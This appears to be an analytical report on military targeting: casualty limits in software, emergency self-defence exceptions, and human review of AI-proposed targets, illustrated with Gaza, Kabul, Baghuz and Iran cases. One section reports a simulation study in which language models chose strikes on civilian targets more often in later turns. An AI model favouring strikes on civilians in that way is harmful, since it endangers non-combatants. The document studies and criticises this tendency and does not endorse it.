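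According to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, the army acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement, but said it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It also said that Hamas places itself among civilians. In JTA's view, the Times investigation confirmed and deepened the earlier Israeli reporting.

The reported limit of 20 is lower than the American limit of 30 in 2003, so the number alone can't explain why the Israeli rules drew so much criticism. The ranks of the target and the approver also matter. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the limit of 20 applied to strikes on relatively low-level members of Hamas. A mid-ranking officer alone could accept 20 deaths to kill one of thousands of fighters, which is a different judgment from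 accepting 20 to kill a head of state's military planner.

A limit on how many civilians each strike may endanger does not restrict the number of strikes. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, or at least 2,040 in total. According to the Times, the army's high command ordered on 8 October that strikes could together endanger up to 500 civilians a day, then lifted that cap two days later. Five hundred a day is extremely high, and officers could have read it as a quota, but a daily cap at least restricts the total.

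JTA reports an estimated death toll of more than 15,000 in the first two months. The new rules contributed to that toll, but nobody outside the army can say by how much. Israel also dropped many more bombs than in earlier wars, gave fewer warnings and used less intelligence for each strike, in a very crowded territory.

### When the limit becomes a setting

If software sorts proposed strikes by who must approve them, the casualty limit becomes a value in a settings file. Suppose a program has 1,000 proposed strikes. Of these, 600 have a casualty estimate of zero, 250 have estimates from 1 to 5 (averaging 3), 130 have estimates from 6 to 20 (averaging 12), and 20 have estimates above 20. The table shows how three limits would affect this invented list.

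| Limit | Strikes that need higher approval | Predicted casualties in all other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 150 | 750 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,310 |

Raising the casualty limit from 0 to 20 means that 380 strikes, with a total of 2,310 predicted casualties, no longer need a senior officer's approval. The strikes themselves are the same, and nobody has had to justify any of them.

A general could make the same change with a written order, but officers would have to read and apply it, and some might hesitate or ask a lawyer. A new setting takes effect everywhere at once, and the person at the screen may see only that a strike no longer needs a second approval. This can also protect civilians. If the general lowers the limit, every later proposal will follow the new rule, including those from units that haven't heard about the change.

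Devitt (2023) argues that AI will amplify "at speed and scale" whatever values people program into it. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes real accidents from civilian deaths that follow foreseeably from rules of engagement. If a program applies a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike to thousands of strikes, many of the deaths will be foreseeable. Investigators who look only at the officer who approved one strike will miss the person who set the limit.

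Casualty limits that vary with the target create another difficulty because they depend on correct identification. Suppose a program's limit is 30 for top leaders and zero for ordinary fighters. If it misidentifies a fighter as a leader with a similar name, it will also apply the limit of 30, and the strike may not get the second approval that might have caught the error.

### How language models choose targets

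A language model that suggests strikes may have a tolerance for civilian harm that nobody chose. Drinkall tried to measure this tolerance in three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an imaginary 14-turn air war. Each country chose three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike, five each on military targets, civilian targets and dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, 10 each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

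To score the harm, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty figure, the average from three real attacks in the past ten years. A bridge counted as 5 casualties, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
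| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The average casualty figure for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulations to 27.7 in the last five. The choice of model made more difference than the region. With so few runs, though, the only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian targets struck was between LLaMA and Gemini.

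The results are easy to overstate. Each simulation allowed 252 actions, so even LLaMA's strikes on civilian targets were only about 1.4 percent of the total. Half the options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. The casualty figures measure which kinds of target a model picked, and are little help in predicting how it would weigh a stated number of deaths against a stated advantage. All three models are also far behind those of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

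The rise over time is the most useful finding for designing an approval process. If newer models behave similarly, a commander who tests one on single questions may see only its most cautious behaviour. A numerical limit set outside the model would be the same on turn 14 as on turn 1.

But a casualty limit would send the worst choices for approval when they should be blocked. With a limit of 20, a strike on the refugee camp would go to a more senior officer. Deliberately attacking a refugee camp is illegal whatever the number of casualties, so the no-strike list and target validation have to stop the strike before anyone is asked to approve it.

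### When higher approval is a real check

Referring a decision to a superior helps only if the superior might refuse. Gersten's superiors had the same mission, trusted the officer who called them, and had minutes to decide. The process for Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 gave a veto to people from different organisations, including the host country's government, who had their own reasons to object. That process was slower, but it was probably a much stronger check than another approval from the same chain of command.

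An armed force can check whether its approvers ever refuse a strike by recording every request and answer. It could also occasionally slip in a practice request that should be refused, such as one with an out-of-date casualty estimate. If a general approves ten of these in a row, the approval step isn't working, however senior the general is.

Senior officers also need enough time to review each request. In the invented list of 1,000 strikes, with a limit of zero, 400 of them need senior approval, which takes 100 hours at 15 minutes each. If the list covers a single day, the approvers will either stop reading the requests or ask for a higher limit. The alternative is to strike less often, which commanders will accept only if someone above them insists. Software that produces targets faster makes the shortage of time worse unless the number of qualified approvers grows too.

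A limit on casualties per strike should come with a limit on total casualties, at which commanders must stop and explain themselves to a superior. The total should include the casualties that investigators find as well as those that analysts predicted. Otherwise a command whose estimates are always zero, as the one for Hawija was, would never reach the limit.

The remaining weak point is the power to change the limit. If a colonel needs a general's permission to exceed the limit but can raise it alone, the colonel can avoid asking. Whoever raises the limit should be at least as senior as the person who can approve exceptions to it, and the increase should expire after a few days unless that person renews it. Israel raised its limits within hours of the Hamas attack. It later tightened some of the rules, but in December 2024 the Times found that the army still officially tolerated more civilian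 casualties than before the war.

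## Urgent strikes and exceptions to the procedure

Suppose the enemy loads the rockets from the warehouse onto a truck and drives away, or opens fire from the warehouse on a passing patrol. The staff no longer have days to identify the target, estimate the harm and get approval, and people may die while they try. Armed forces therefore have faster procedures for strikes, which shorten some checks and drop others. Troops need these procedures in an emergency, but can be tempted to use them at other times.

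### What the faster routes leave out

Dynamic targeting shortens the usual steps, including the estimate of civilian harm. For a planned strike, a certified analyst makes the estimate in an operations centre. For a truck that is about to disappear, the estimate may come from the aircrew, a forward observer or a joint terminal attack controller, who directs aircraft onto targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in their 2015 instruction, call this field estimate "a degraded mode" of the method and warn that it can increase the risk.

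A field estimate is usually spoken, so the Joint Chiefs want someone to document it for later review. They also want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain. The observer should still use the standard tables, but normally can't use Level 4, which depends on knowing what the houses are made of. This limit is sensible because a hurried observer could easily misjudge the materials.

A moving truck is harder to plan for, because the estimate has to be made for the place where the truck will be when the bomb explodes. At 50 kilometres an hour, a truck travels more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. The Joint Chiefs suggest that planners draw the danger radius around each house along the likely route instead of around the truck. The crew can then strike on any stretch of road they are confident lies outside the circles. Because planners do the slow work beforehand, the crew has a simpler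 decision to make in the emergency.

Self-defence is a broader exception. The Joint Chiefs state that the collateral damage method does not limit a commander's right of self-defence, although the force used should not exceed what a decisive response requires. The right covers "demonstrated hostile intent" as well as hostile acts, so troops need not wait for the enemy to shoot first. In Syria, American troops could also invoke self-defence to protect local allies, and could call in aircraft directly, without the usual review by lawyers and analysts.

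Attacking a protected site is normally slow because the command must first change the site's records. If fighters occupy a school, the command adds a second, "hostile" code to the school's database record, moves the school from the no-strike list to a target list, and notes the time and reason. Under the 2015 instruction, forces may attack without these changes if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the site. The secretary of defense can withdraw this permission for a particular operation. For hospitals, the Joint Chiefs also cite the Geneva Conventions, under which protection ends only after a warning has been ignored.

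The exceptions let forces knowingly attack a listed site, but forces must still check the list, as the Joint Chiefs require even for dynamic targets. The instruction doesn't specify who must confirm the military use in an urgent case, and the exceptions set aside the paragraph that contains the duty to record the reason.

Some of these exceptions are unavoidable. A patrol under fire from a school can't wait for a database entry to change, and a rule that made it wait would encourage the enemy to fight from schools.

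### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In the last days of the American evacuation from Kabul airport, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard, killing seven children and three men, including the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, gave the official timeline nearly three weeks later in a briefing published as CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021).

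Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. In the 36 hours before the strike, the Americans received more than 60 reports of further threats, and several mentioned a white Corolla. As many as six drones were watching a compound linked to the group when a white Corolla arrived at 8.52 am. Its occupants collected a bag, and the drones followed the car for the rest of the day. At another compound, which housed an aid organisation's office, the men unloaded bags and jugs and later filled the boot with what the strike cell took for explosives. At 4.51 pm the car pulled into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit it at 4.53.

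McKenzie insisted that "this was not a rushed strike", yet also told reporters that extreme time pressure had ruled out studying the target's pattern of life. Both statements make sense because the strike cell had watched the car for eight hours but had about two minutes to study the courtyard it was about to hit.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias, communication breakdowns and errors in execution, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports, for example, that the cell assumed a computer bag in the car held explosives because the airport bomber had carried one.

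More hours of the same surveillance could make this kind of error worse by making the cell more confident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that after the car's first stop there was a 1 in 100 chance that it belonged to an attacker, and that the cell then saw ten ambiguous acts, such as a man loading a jug. If aid workers do these things as often as bombers, the chance should stay at 1 in 100. But if the cell treats each act as twice as likely to come from a bomber, its estimate rises to 24 percent after five acts and 91 percent after ten.

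Two checks were weakened, the identification of the car and the search for civilians around it. The strike cell and the leaders at the airport made the decision under self-defence rules that required only reasonable certainty. McKenzie, who took responsibility for the strike, expected later attacks on the same group in Afghanistan to face a higher standard.

More time watching the courtyard might well have helped. Said's team later found a child in video from about two minutes before the launch, though Said called the child "100% not obvious" to someone watching live. After the first reports of casualties, the cell reviewed its footage and noticed partly hidden figures moving in the compound. One witness learned of possible civilian casualties about 20 minutes after the strike, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within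 hours*. But waiting was also risky, because the stationary car might have driven off to a busier street or the airport.

Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, including a "red team" to argue against the prevailing reading of the intelligence, according to CBS News. His other recommendations were to share information more widely during a strike and to review how cells check for civilians. The Truth International reported that Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts but would not necessarily have prevented the strike. That is a good argument for the red team, since sharing a mistaken interpretation more widely may simply persuade more people of it.

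Said warned against drawing wider lessons from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that Said's own account gives reasons to question the methods behind the whole drone programme. The 2015 attack on Basim Razzo's house in Mosul supports that view, because analysts in that case also misread video of ordinary life.

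### Baghuz, 18 March 2019

By March 2019, Islamic State held only a small camp beside the Euphrates at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, where thousands of women and children were living among its fighters. *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (Just Security, 2021) gives Central Command's account of 18 March. As many as 200 fighters attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), America's local partners, at around 4 am. About six hours later, SDF fighters in danger of being overrun asked for air support. The SDF said the area was clear of civilians, and the nearest American ground troops said they could see none. An American special operations strike cell then had an F-15 drop three 500-pound bombs.

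The only drone the cell was using had a standard-definition camera, and its operators saw no civilians. A second drone was filming the same ground in high definition, but the cell didn't know it was there. *US covered up devastating air strike in Syria in 2019*, The Irish Times' reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that staff at the air headquarters in Qatar watched the high-definition footage in disbelief and that one analyst typed, "We just dropped on 50 women and children."

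Central Command later acknowledged about 80 deaths. It counted 16 as fighters and at least four as civilians, and couldn't establish the status of the other 60 or so. People who saw the high-definition video told the Times it showed two or three armed men near the crowd and no fighting. An Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, reported a possible war crime and alleged that the unit had put false entries in its strike log. General Michael Garrett, who led a later review for the Pentagon, rejected these allegations in U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022). Garrett found that the ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were present, had relied on data that was "not fully accurate", and had not broken the law or the rules of engagement.

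The public can't settle this dispute, because the full review is unpublished. But both sides accept that the cell never saw the better video, so the search for civilians relied on a poorer camera. The coalition had also used up its drones' smaller missiles, which limited the choice of weapon. The ground commander authorised the strike under defensive rules approved by the president. Secrecy also contributed, because the task force hadn't told the headquarters in Qatar that a strike was coming.

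A little more time would have helped if the cell had used it to call Qatar. According to the Times, five minutes passed between the first bomb and the next two. Someone watching the high-definition video might have stopped the later bombs if they had known whom to call.

The military's own investigation recommended requiring high-definition video for similar strikes and coordination with any coalition surveillance aircraft in the area, and Central Command adopted both requirements. Just Security argues that by doing so, the command conceded that these precautions were feasible even in self-defence. This is persuasive for coordination, which may require only a call. A strict camera rule is harder to justify, because it could block a strike when the only drone overhead has a poor camera, and the position could then be overrun.

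### Talon Anvil

The strike cell responsible for the Baghuz strike was a secret unit called Talon Anvil, according to a Times investigation summarised by Stars and Stripes (2021). It worked around the clock from 2014 to 2019, sometimes with fewer than 20 people, and a non-commissioned officer from Delta Force, an Army commando unit, often led the shift. Most of its targets were Islamic State fighters. But officials who had worked with it on hundreds of strikes told the Times that it often attacked on little evidence, and improperly justified strikes far from any fighting as self-defence.

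Before a planned strike in Syria, drones watched for days or weeks, analysts separated fighters from civilians, and lawyers checked the findings. Commanders in Qatar sometimes refused a strike when the task force hadn't met these requirements. By claiming self-defence, the task force could avoid most of that scrutiny. According to an Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes it called in, about 80 percent were classed as self-defence by late 2018. Yet the task force usually had only an advisory role, and its soldiers were normally well behind the front line.

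Two decisions higher in the chain of command let the people who wanted to strike decide for themselves whether the emergency route applied. In 2016 the military relaxed its procedures and gave commanders on the ground more authority to approve strikes. The rules also defined hostile intent so loosely that driving a car miles from friendly forces could sometimes count.

The cell probably had enough time in many of these cases. If a target was miles from the nearest ally, the cell could have sent the strike through the normal process, at the risk of losing the target. A longer deadline would have changed nothing, because the cell was avoiding the process itself.

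Larry Lewis, who had advised the Pentagon on civilian casualties, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in each year that Talon Anvil operated, and was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the self-defence claims, because the two wars differed in other ways. Several senior special operations officers denied any widespread carelessness. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign in 2016 and 2017, attributed the civilian deaths to "the misfortunes of war". Much of the case against the unit rests on anonymous officials, but they reported that pilots refused to drop bombs on doubtful targets, CIA officials complained, and some members of the cell declined to take part in strikes.

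### Would faster software leave more time for checks?

Whether a target is urgent depends partly on how long the normal procedure takes. If the procedure takes a day, a rocket launcher that will move this evening is a dynamic target. If software cuts the work to an hour, staff can put the same launcher through the normal procedure. AI could therefore move some strikes out of the urgent route.

It could also restore checks within that route. With a suitable program, a controller could get a full estimate in the time it now takes to make a field one, if someone had already recorded what the nearby houses were made of. At Baghuz, a display of every drone overhead would have shown the strike cell that one had a better camera. In Kabul, a program that detects people might have detected the child. Each of these checks would have delayed the strike by a few seconds at most, unless it found a problem.

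So far, this argument rests mostly on hindsight and on what software might do. The Kabul strike also casts doubt on the assumption that people use extra time to question their own judgment. The strike cell had eight hours and plenty of drones, but it grew more confident in a mistaken conclusion.

The opposite worry is that AI will make the urgent route the usual one. Detection software is especially good at finding fleeting targets, such as vehicles on a road. Suppose a headquarters prepares 20 planned strikes a day and carries out 5 urgent ones. If new software raises the number of urgent strikes to 80, their share rises from 20 to 80 percent, even though nobody has changed or abused a rule.

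Urgent strikes can become more frequent even as each one becomes safer. As with faster estimates of civilian harm, a large enough rise in their number would increase the total harm.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Their warning did not rest on measurements. The opening of the Iran campaign is better evidence that commanders use saved time to strike more targets, although most of those strikes were presumably planned. Talon Anvil shows that an exception can become the usual procedure when people merely interpret the rules broadly, and AI would give them many more occasions to do so.

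AI could also weaken the standard for hostile intent. If a program gives a car a threat score of 87 out of 100 because of its route and speed, a tired officer may treat the score as the "demonstrated" intent that self-defence requires. But the score is a prediction based on other people's behaviour, and the driver has not demonstrated any hostile intent. Such scores could make almost any suspicious vehicle look like an emergency.

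Automation is most likely to help troops under fire, because it can give them checks that they would otherwise have to skip. It is most likely to do harm when the target is fleeting but not an immediate threat, because a commander can use the saved minutes to attack something else. To prevent that, a rule would have to reserve some of those minutes for a check. If a vehicle doesn't yet threaten anyone, for example, the rule might require a ten-minute review by someone who hasn't spent the day following it.

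### Keeping exceptions rare

A narrow trigger would describe facts that someone else can check, such as who is firing, how far away they are, and what will probably happen if the strike is delayed by ten minutes. "Imminent threat" is too loose, because the Kabul cell sincerely believed it faced one. Troops under fire have to judge the emergency for themselves, but when nobody has fired yet, someone outside the strike cell should agree that the threat is real.

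The trigger should also suspend only the steps for which there is no time. The crew at Kunduz did not check the coordinates against the no-strike list, but that check takes less than a second, so hardly any emergency justifies skipping it. Asking who else has a camera overhead usually doesn't take much longer.

Each use of the exception needs a record the unit can't edit. Two sources told the Times that members of Talon Anvil habitually turned drone cameras away at key moments, and Korsak's disputed allegation concerned entries the unit itself had written. A system could automatically save the video, the radio call with the field estimate, and the positions of the target and the nearest friendly troops. The person invoking self-defence would only have to add a sentence giving the reason.

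With such records, a headquarters could count how often each unit uses the exception. Any one of the task force's self-defence claims might have looked plausible, but a rate of 80 percent is very hard to explain when advisers are usually behind the front. The count shouldn't become a hard limit, since a unit in a desperate battle may need the exception every hour, and a commander near the limit might hesitate to help it. If the count rises suddenly, someone with the authority to ask why should visit the unit promptly.

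Reviewers from outside the unit should examine a random sample of urgent strikes, including those that nobody has complained about. After the Baghuz strike, the only immediate assessment came from the ground unit that had ordered it. Reviewers could first compare the stated threat with the recorded distances, which would quickly expose a claim of self-defence against a car miles from anyone it could threaten. If a unit's claims repeatedly fail this test, it should need another headquarters' approval to declare an emergency unless it is under fire.

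## Human review when software proposes the targets

Requiring another headquarters to approve a strike helps only if someone there can refuse it. Refusing is harder when software has proposed the target, because the reviewer starts from a finished recommendation and may have only the program's own data to check it against. Armed forces still rely heavily on this reviewer when they defend AI targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," DefenseScoop reported.

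### What it takes to refuse

A reviewer needs four things to turn down a target: evidence that the program did not supply, time to study it, authority to stop the strike, and reason to believe that refusing won't damage their career. A bad strike can go ahead if any one of these is missing. The analyst who noticed the school at Minab had good evidence and years to study it, but no authority over the target list. The Dutch officers in Qatar could veto the Hawija strike, but had no intelligence of their own to question the American estimate with. The headquarters that received the coordinates of the Kunduz hospital had the no-strike list and could have called off the crew, but had about a minute to act.

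AI can save time and gather evidence, but commanders may use the saved time on more targets, and the evidence may all come through one system. AI does not improve a reviewer's authority or career prospects, which depend on the people in charge.

Fear of a penalty is the hardest of these problems to see from outside, because a reviewer who keeps quiet about a doubt leaves no record of it. Reviewers also risk more blame for blocking a good target than for approving a bad one, since many people sign the file for an approved target, but the person who blocked one may be the only person to blame if the enemy later fires from it.

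### What a military lawyer can and cannot stop

The legal adviser has the clearest duty to raise objections. Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and American forces do so too. The commander may go ahead despite the adviser's objections, but the advice can still carry great weight. In 2001, Mullah Omar was able to drive away from Kandahar because of a lawyer's doubts.

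When software marks a man as a fighter and proposes him as a target, the lawyer most needs to know the signs the program counted, its threshold and its error rate, which Wolf wants armed forces to examine before deployment. The target folder may not contain this information, and a lawyer on a night shift can't work it out from one man's file. A lawyer therefore has to review the program before anyone uses it to nominate people.

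In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. These officers, the judge advocates general, run their services' legal branches and influence the careers of the lawyers who advise on strikes. They do not approve strikes themselves. Federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with their independent advice, but it doesn't guarantee their jobs.

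Any effect on targeting would therefore be indirect. There is no public evidence that a lawyer has since approved a strike they would once have opposed, and such evidence would be very hard to collect. But an adviser without a veto can do little except object, and the dismissals gave younger lawyers a reason to think objecting is risky.

### Paying someone to disagree

The red team that General Said proposed for strike cells after the Kabul strike has a precedent. Israel's military intelligence service set up a "devil's advocate" office after it failed to foresee the attack that began the 1973 war.

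The arrangement removes some of the penalty for disagreeing, because dissenters don't have to justify speaking up. But colleagues may discount an objection that someone was required to make. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking in a group than a person playing devil's advocate did.

The timing of the objection may matter too. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers. The adviser then recommended protecting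 civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. After the first recommendation, 49 percent of the cadets with a robot adviser changed their answers, compared with 48 percent of those with a human one.

The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment could measure how easily advice sways people but not how often it misleads them. Every cadet received advice, so some who changed their minds might have done so without it. Even so, a commander who hears the case for a strike, decides, and only then hears from the red team may be swayed mostly by the order of the briefings. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together.

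A red team also needs something specific to challenge. For a target that software has proposed, it could write down the most plausible innocent explanation of the same data and the evidence that would distinguish that explanation from the software's. For the warehouse, the trucks might be delivering grain, and a photograph of one being unloaded might show which explanation is right. A language model could draft such a challenge for every target at little expense. The challenge would be much less useful if the model had only the fused display that produced the recommendation.

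### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's targeting software is the best-known and most disputed test of human review. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, reportedly proposes buildings and other facilities as targets. RUSI, a British defence research institute, notes that Israel announced a "targeting directorate" in 2019, after earlier conflicts in which its air force had run out of targets within a few weeks. According to The Conversation's summary of reporting by +972, the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically".

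Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972, reports that the Lavender program used mass surveillance data to score almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Abraham also cites a book that the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit wrote under a pen name, which lists signs that such a program might use, including being in a messaging group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

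Fortune (2024) relayed reports that the software marked as many as 37,000 people, with an accuracy of about 90 percent. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true number also depends on what counts as belonging to an armed group, a standard that +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* describes as lax.

Abraham (quoted in Longreads, 2024) writes that early in the war officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Officers presumably reasoned that the armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check can't detect a man the program wrongly marked. If all 3,700 mistakes were men, officers could have spent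 ten minutes confirming the sex of each target and removed none of the mistakes.

The Israeli army (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

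RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin draw on later Washington Post reporting and think the claim that decisions were made in seconds was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

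The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what its directives require, while +972's sources described what some officers did in the first weeks of the war. Whether reviews took only 20 seconds may also matter less than it seems. If commanders accepted weak evidence of membership, a careful analyst applying their standard would have approved many of the same people. The army could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many people its analysts rejected after Lavender marked them, and why.

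### The pace of the Iran war

The pace of strikes is better documented for the 2026 campaign against Iran, because Central Command (CENTCOM) published running totals. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) and, by the command's count, more than 1,250 in the first 48 (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*). The total was about 6,000 after 13 days (CENTCOM, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026) and more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day (CENTCOM, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). After the first day, American forces hit an average of about 325 targets a day.

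General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, LatestLY reported. These are all counts of targets that American forces attacked. The military has not said how many proposals its reviewers rejected, or how many of the targets were proposed by software.

Cooper confirmed that the command was using AI but named no system. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Maven was central to the effort. In September a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of those users may have nothing to do with choosing targets.

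Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting. Nothing public contradicts the claim that people formally made the decisions, but that leaves open how much attention each target received. Earlier exercises give some idea of the army's aims. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If a cell of 20 divided that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

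Much of the old cell's work was presumably moving data by hand, and losing that work does no harm. But some of those 2,000 people must also have noticed mistakes in the data while handling it.

A fast campaign also uses up the best targets first. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources, cited by O'Connor. A commander in that position can slow down or accept weaker nominations. One of Abraham's sources said that in Gaza, the army attacked people with lower scores on days when too few people met the usual threshold.

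### Twenty reviewers, a thousand targets

A rough calculation shows what such a pace does to review. It rests on invented assumptions:

- software proposes 1,000 targets that need review in one day;
- 20 reviewers work 12 hours each without a break, and one of them looks at each target;
- 10 percent of the proposals are wrong;
- the reviewers catch half of the wrong ones and approve all the others.

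The reviewers have 240 hours in total, or 14.4 minutes per target. They catch 50 of the 100 wrong proposals and approve the other 50. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| | Minutes per review | Wrong targets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 14.4 | 50 |
| Two reviewers per target, with unrelated mistakes | 7.2 | 25 |
| Two reviewers per target, reading the same data | 7.2 | 45 |
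| Program wrong 5 percent of the time | 14.4 | 25 |
| 325 targets a day | 44.3 | 16 |

The row for shared data assumes that the second reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors the first one missed. Both read the same wrong labels, so the second can find only slips such as a swapped digit or a skipped line. The same 20 people do both reviews, which leaves less time for the first. The table generously assumes that people with half the time catch as many errors.

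These figures don't describe the first day in Iran. Many of the targets had been on file for years, so staff could have reviewed them before the war, and nobody has published the number of reviewers. The average can also overstate the time available. Caine's 4,000 dynamic targets come to about 105 a day, which would give 20 reviewers more than two hours for each, but a launcher about to drive off has to be reviewed in minutes.

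The calculation also assumes that reviewers are interchangeable. If three of the 20 are lawyers and a lawyer has to see every target, each target gets just over two minutes of legal review. People also don't work equally well for 12 hours. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

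Dividing the time unequally would help. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of 800 isolated targets, such as radars in the desert, they would have 52 minutes for each of the 200 nearest to homes. The targets would have to be sorted by what is near them, because a file that labelled the Minab school as part of a naval base might otherwise have received only a five-minute review.

The errors may also share a cause. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that design flaws can easily have outsized effects when one system does so much of the work of combining intelligence. The 100 wrong proposals might all be buildings whose use changed after the same old survey. A reviewer who recognised the pattern could stop them all at once, but only if they were able to suspend a whole batch of targets and not just the one on the screen.

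### When crews overruled the machine, and when they trusted it

People supervised automated weapons badly long before Maven. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Navy investigators found that the ship's recorded data showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder signal, while crew members believed it was descending towards them.

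In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error by an automated aid. The crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made the error worse.

Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the airmen, but it would have been the wrong advice on the Vincennes. The failure there was an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a program's output when it deserves more trust than one's own judgment. In both cases people had minutes or less to decide and no easy way to check whether the system was right.

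### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. They then heard a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for people who knew a little more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. These figures include switches after both good and bad advice, so they don't show which group made the best decisions.

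In the first of two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilian allies, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. When it agreed, their confidence rose. A second reviewer who merely repeats the first one's reading may likewise make a commander more confident without adding any evidence.

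Participants could check the robot's assessment only against a fleeting memory, so the experiment shows more about how people decide without evidence than about carelessness. But an officer who sees only a score is in a similar position.

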